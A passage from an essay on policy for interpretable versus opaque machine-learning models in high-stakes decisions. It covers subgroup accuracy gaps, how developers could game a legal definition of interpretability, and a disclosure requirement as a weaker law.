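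The average may also hide a large difference for a small group. If 50 of 1,000 patients have a rare form of a disease, a model that makes ten more mistakes on them loses only one percentage point of accuracy overall, but 20 points within the group. The result also depends on where the models are tested. In the hospital where the X-ray machine used gave a clue to the diagnosis, the opaque pneumonia model might have beaten an interpretable one that ignored the clue, and the law would have allowed the hospital to keep the opaque model.

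The law would also have to define "interpretable". Otherwise a developer could attach a few named concepts to a large residual and claim to comply. A regulator could check for this by switching off the residual and measuring how much accuracy remains.

A weaker law could require only that anyone who sells an opaque model for high-stakes decisions publish the accuracy, on the same cases, of the best interpretable model they could build. Developers would have to try to build one, though they might not try very hard, and buyers could see how much accuracy the opaque model added.
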